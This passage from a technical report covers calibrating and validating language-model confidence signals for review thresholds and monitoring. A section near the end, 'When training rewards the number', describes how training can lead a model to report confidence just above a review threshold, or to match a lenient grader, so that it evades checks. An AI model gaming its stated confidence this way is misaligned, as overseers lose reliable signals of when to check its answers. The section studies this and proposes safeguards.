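In the invented example of 100 answers, channel A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70, so the system reviews all of them, at a total cost of 100. With channel B, the system accepts 60 answers, of which 3 are wrong, and reviews the other 40. Each accepted error costs 10 and each review costs 1, so the total is $3 \times 10 + 40 = 70$.

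| Policy | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 300 | 900 |
| Review everything (channel A) | 100 | 100 |
| Channel B, original values | 70 | 130 |
| Channel B, remapped values | 70 | 100 |

At the higher error cost, the threshold for accepting an answer without review is 96.7%. Answers that channel B rates at 0.99, its top value, clear this threshold but are right only 95% of the time, so the system accepts answers it should have reviewed. The same overconfidence did no harm at the lower error cost. Even when remapped, channel B saves money only if an error costs between about 1.5 and 20 times as much as a check. Below that range it is cheaper to accept every answer, and above it to review every answer.

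### Ranking, level and monitoring

A review team with time for 40 checks needs only a ranking of the answers, so recalibration would not change its results. If it checks the 40 answers with the lowest confidence under channel B, it finds 27 of the 30 errors, while 40 random checks would find 12 on average.

A percentage shown to a user needs to match how often answers given that percentage are correct, because the user has no labelled data to correct it with. It should also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A cost-based threshold needs confidence scores with both properties, although a developer can compensate for scores that are too high or too low by fitting the threshold on labelled answers. If the model states the same few values for most answers, there may be no threshold close to the ideal one.

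Monitoring is more demanding. An operator without fresh labels might track average confidence and treat a fall as a sign that accuracy has dropped, but this works only if confidence falls when the questions get harder. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers, then compared several channels. Each cell gives accuracy, then average confidence.

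| Questions | Verbalized confidence | Sampling consistency | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.2%, 99.7% | 86.0%, 86.8% | 86.0%, 81.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 43.0%, 95.6% | 47.3%, 57.6% | 47.3%, 66.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.0%, 96.3% | 34.7%, 60.3% | 34.7%, 63.8% |

Accuracy was about 50 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a hard school math competition, than on MATH-500. Average verbalized confidence was only 3 points lower, so an operator monitoring it would hardly have noticed the drop in accuracy. Sampling consistency fell by 27 points and token probability by 18, enough to alert an operator but not to estimate the new accuracy. The AIME results are less precise because each set has only 30 problems.

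The published ECE for verbalized confidence also excludes replies without a usable confidence value, which is how it can be 0.059 on MATH-500 even though average confidence is 14.5 points above accuracy. We calculate that at least 9% of the replies had no usable value, and that these were wrong more often than the rest. A system that accepts an answer when the confidence value is missing would therefore let through some of its least reliable answers.

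### Scoring verbalized confidence by its decisions

In the review example, the payoffs are 0 for accepting a right answer, −10 for accepting a wrong one and −1 for a check. Adding 1 to each gives 1, −9 and 0 without changing the best decision. For any threshold $t$, the equivalent payoffs are 1, $-t/(1-t)$ and 0. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence $s$ then scores

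$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if right,} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The expected score, $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, is highest when the stated confidence $s$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. Abstaining at every threshold scores 0. Channel A scores 0.34, and channel B scores 0.45, which rises to 0.50 after remapping.

Wu and colleagues asked 12 models for an answer and a confidence value.

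| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | 75.3% to 92.1% | 2.6% to 14.2% | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 5.0% to 85.0% | 5.9% to 84.7% | −6.52 to 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 8.5% to 32.9% | 49.0% to 84.2% | −3.86 to −0.48 |

On SimpleQA, every model's verbalized confidence scored worse than never answering. But the size of a negative score depends heavily on a few extreme confidence values. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer scores −3.6 if the model states 99% and −8.2 if it states 100%. More than half of the larger penalty comes from thresholds above 0.99, which apply only when an error costs over 100 times as much as a check. At a threshold of 0.9, the two wrong answers count equally. A developer who knows the costs of errors and checks should therefore score the channel at the threshold those costs imply.

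The researchers then recalibrated five models with isotonic regression. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B's ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5% and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.024. We calculate that giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, 19.4%, would have produced a BAS of 0.020. The other four models also scored close to what they would have with a constant confidence equal to their accuracy. Recalibration stopped the harmful decisions, but the recalibrated confidences were almost no help in choosing which answers to accept.

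Fifty labelled answers were enough to correct gpt-oss-120b's overall level of confidence. ECE was 6.3% after fitting on 50 answers, compared with 6.0% on 1,000 and 23.9% on 10. The fit mainly had to account for how rarely the model was right. Checking that errors are rare among accepted answers takes many more labels.

### Clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto argue for drawing ten samples when errors would be serious. At temperature 1, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.665 for Mistral 7B to 0.898 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. DeepSeek also had the highest ECE of the ten open models, at 0.119, so its scores would work well for sorting a review queue but would need recalibration before a doctor saw them. The paper is less clear about verbalized confidence, because it reports results for certainty scores in the main text but states in an appendix that the study excluded such methods.

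One threshold may not suit every specialty. For GPT-4.1, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 on cardiology questions and 0.71 on clinical laboratory science, although the model was more accurate on the latter (93% against 89%). These figures are noisy because each is based on few errors. In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.50 and an accuracy of 31%, compared with an accuracy of at least 87% in the ten other specialties. All the open models did badly there too, so the answer key may be wrong. The published scores for that specialty are also inconsistent. The average of ECE and Brier score is 0.016, which implies a Brier score of at most 0.032, but an AUROC of 0.50 would require at least 0.078.

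Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, which replaces the confidence number with a set of options meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. This suits review because it gives the reviewer a shortlist. DeepSeek's sets averaged 1.18 options and contained the right one 93.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's averaged 1.08 options but contained the right one only 85.5% of the time, so users also need to check whether a model's sets reach the target rate.

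### Which APIs return token probabilities

In late 2026, the three large American providers offer little access to token probabilities on their strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

A product that depends on token probabilities can lose them without warning. Google introduced logprobs on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer later reported an error with them in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, after using the feature without trouble until that day. In 2026 J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models didn't return logprobs, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. J_Kvt was told that this is intended and that "logprobs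 are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, and this one doesn't cover Gemini 4.

The compatibility layer for using OpenAI's software with Claude ignores the logprobs field. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, most unsupported fields produce no error, so a developer may not notice that the values are missing.

Developers can still sample several answers, but with less control. Anthropic's layer returns one reply per request, so ten samples take ten requests. On Claude 4.7 and newer models, it rejects temperatures below 1 and reduces higher values to 1. OpenAI also tells developers in its guide to remove the temperature setting when a model reasons. Developers therefore can't fit a sampling temperature to improve calibration on these models, but they can still remap the rates of agreement between samples afterwards.

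### The channels compared

| Channel | Access and extra calls | Separating right from wrong | Stability when the prompt changes | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities; none | Often good on short answers | Poor if the instruction to answer briefly changes | Often poor, because the chain predicts the answer |
| Sampling consistency | Text; often ten or more | Often the best, but blind to repeated errors | Varies with temperature; rewording less studied | Good if a program can compare the final answers |
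| P(True) | Token probabilities; one | Fair to good, and often near chance on long answers | Steady on average, but single verdicts can flip | Mixed |
| Verbalized confidence | Text; none or one | Weak in small models, better in some recent large ones | Sensitive to the wording of the confidence request | Better than in ordinary models, but still too high |
| Hedges | Text; one call to a judge model | Depends on the judge | The same phrase means different things on different tasks | Little direct evidence |

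For short answers from an open-weight model, the answer's token probability under the prompt that produced it is a sensible first choice because it adds no cost. For a commercial reasoning model, the practical options are verbalized confidence and repeated sampling. Using the costs above, ten samples are worthwhile if the savings from fewer errors and unnecessary checks cover the cost of nine more calls per question.

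Xia and colleagues left sampling out of their rewording tests, partly because it takes a lot of compute, so its stability under rewording is less certain than that of the single-answer methods.

### Combining channels

A second channel helps only if it contains information about correctness that the first lacks. A simple way to combine two readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ is logistic regression on labelled answers:

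$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2.$$

In Kumaran's residual tests on his four models without reasoning, the category ratings added almost nothing to token probability as a predictor of correctness, but token probability did add to the ratings. This suggests that a system that relied on ratings would probably have gained more from combining the two than one that relied on token probability.

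Asking a model more questions does not guarantee a better score. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues tested two methods. In one, the model gave three guesses with probabilities. In the other, it did the same and then assessed its confidence in a separate step. The extra step lowered BAS in all five models, for example from −0.25 to −0.54 for Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods use verbalized confidence, so the comparison does not test combining different channels.

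Testoni and Calixto combined three signals from a single chain of thought: its length, the number of questions the model asked itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait". They fitted a regression on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. On common specialties, the regression performed nearly as well as semantic entropy without needing further samples, although, unlike semantic entropy, it required labels. The fitted weights differed between models. More uses of "Wait" predicted errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B but correct answers in s1.1-32B, so a formula fitted to one model may be misleading when applied to another.

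### When training rewards the number

A developer may want to train a model to report its confidence accurately. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded right answers and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the training of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B described earlier. As with the Brier score, a model gets the best average result by stating its confidence honestly. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

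This works because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the stated confidence that earns the most reward is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.70$, which is the chance that the grader will accept it. An audit that used the same grader would show the model to be perfectly calibrated. The problem matters most for oversight, where people want a confidence estimate because they can't easily check the answers.

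Training can also distort reported confidence when the report has consequences. If low confidence triggers a review, and training rewards finished tasks, a model can get more reward by stating a number just above the threshold. The size of the rewards matters too. In Guo and colleagues' second method, a model was trained to write a marker when its reasoning seemed unreliable, with rewards of 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right and the marker doesn't affect it, writing the marker earns more reward on average only when $3.5q > 5q - 2(1-q)$, or $q < 0.57$. That is far below the 90% threshold in the review example, so an unmarked answer could still need a check. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers contained a marker, up from 38.0%.

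The evidence that training can weaken the link between confidence and correctness differs by channel. Verbalized confidence is the most vulnerable to this, because a model can change the number it states without changing its answer. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour responses that state high confidence. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, training that rewarded only correct answers left verbalized confidence near its maximum.

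Sahoo's training on planted errors produced no clear change in the calibration of token probabilities, even though it also rewarded confident wording. This is weak evidence that token probabilities resist such training, because the experiment may have been too mild to have an effect. In a check before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Ordinary preference training does inflate token probabilities.

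Sampling consistency remained informative after Ni and colleagues' training, with an AUROC of 0.945 on MATH-500. No reward in that experiment depended on agreement among sampled answers. A reward for matching the majority answer could raise agreement without making the answers more accurate.

One precaution is to keep the monitoring signal out of the model's reward. Ni and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's activations, so high readings did not increase the model's reward. The network had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 over five mathematics sets. Two methods that trained answers and verbalized confidence together did somewhat worse on both measures, and their answers were 5.0 and 9.9 points less accurate. Guo and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly, but they compared their model with the untrained one, so their result can't rule out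 a similar loss of accuracy. The separate network requires access to activations, and the precaution would fail if a developer later rewarded the model for high readings.

### Validating a channel before and after launch

Published rankings can suggest which channel to try first, but developers have to set the threshold on the system that will use it. They can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the model version, the full prompt and the sampling settings. Collect several hundred questions from the intended use, have people mark the answers the system actually gives, and record each confidence reading in the deployed context. As Kim and Kang showed, a threshold fitted under one prompt may fail under another.
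2. Work out the required accuracy from the costs of errors and checks, and send answers with missing readings to review.
3. Use one part of the labelled answers to fit the remapping and the threshold. On the rest, measure coverage, the error rate among accepted answers and the total cost. Compare that cost with accepting everything, reviewing everything and ranking answers by length.
4. Put an interval around the error rate. With 3 errors in 60 accepted answers, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so it doesn't establish that the rate is below the 10% that the review example allows. With 10 errors in 200, it runs from about 2% to 9%.
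5. Repeat the measurement for each important topic, language and type of question, because a good average can hide a group in which the channel fails.
6. Reword the prompt without changing its meaning and count how many answers cross the threshold. This needs no new labels.
7. After launch, have people check a random sample of accepted answers as well as the ones sent to review. Otherwise nobody will see the confident errors. Repeat the validation whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.
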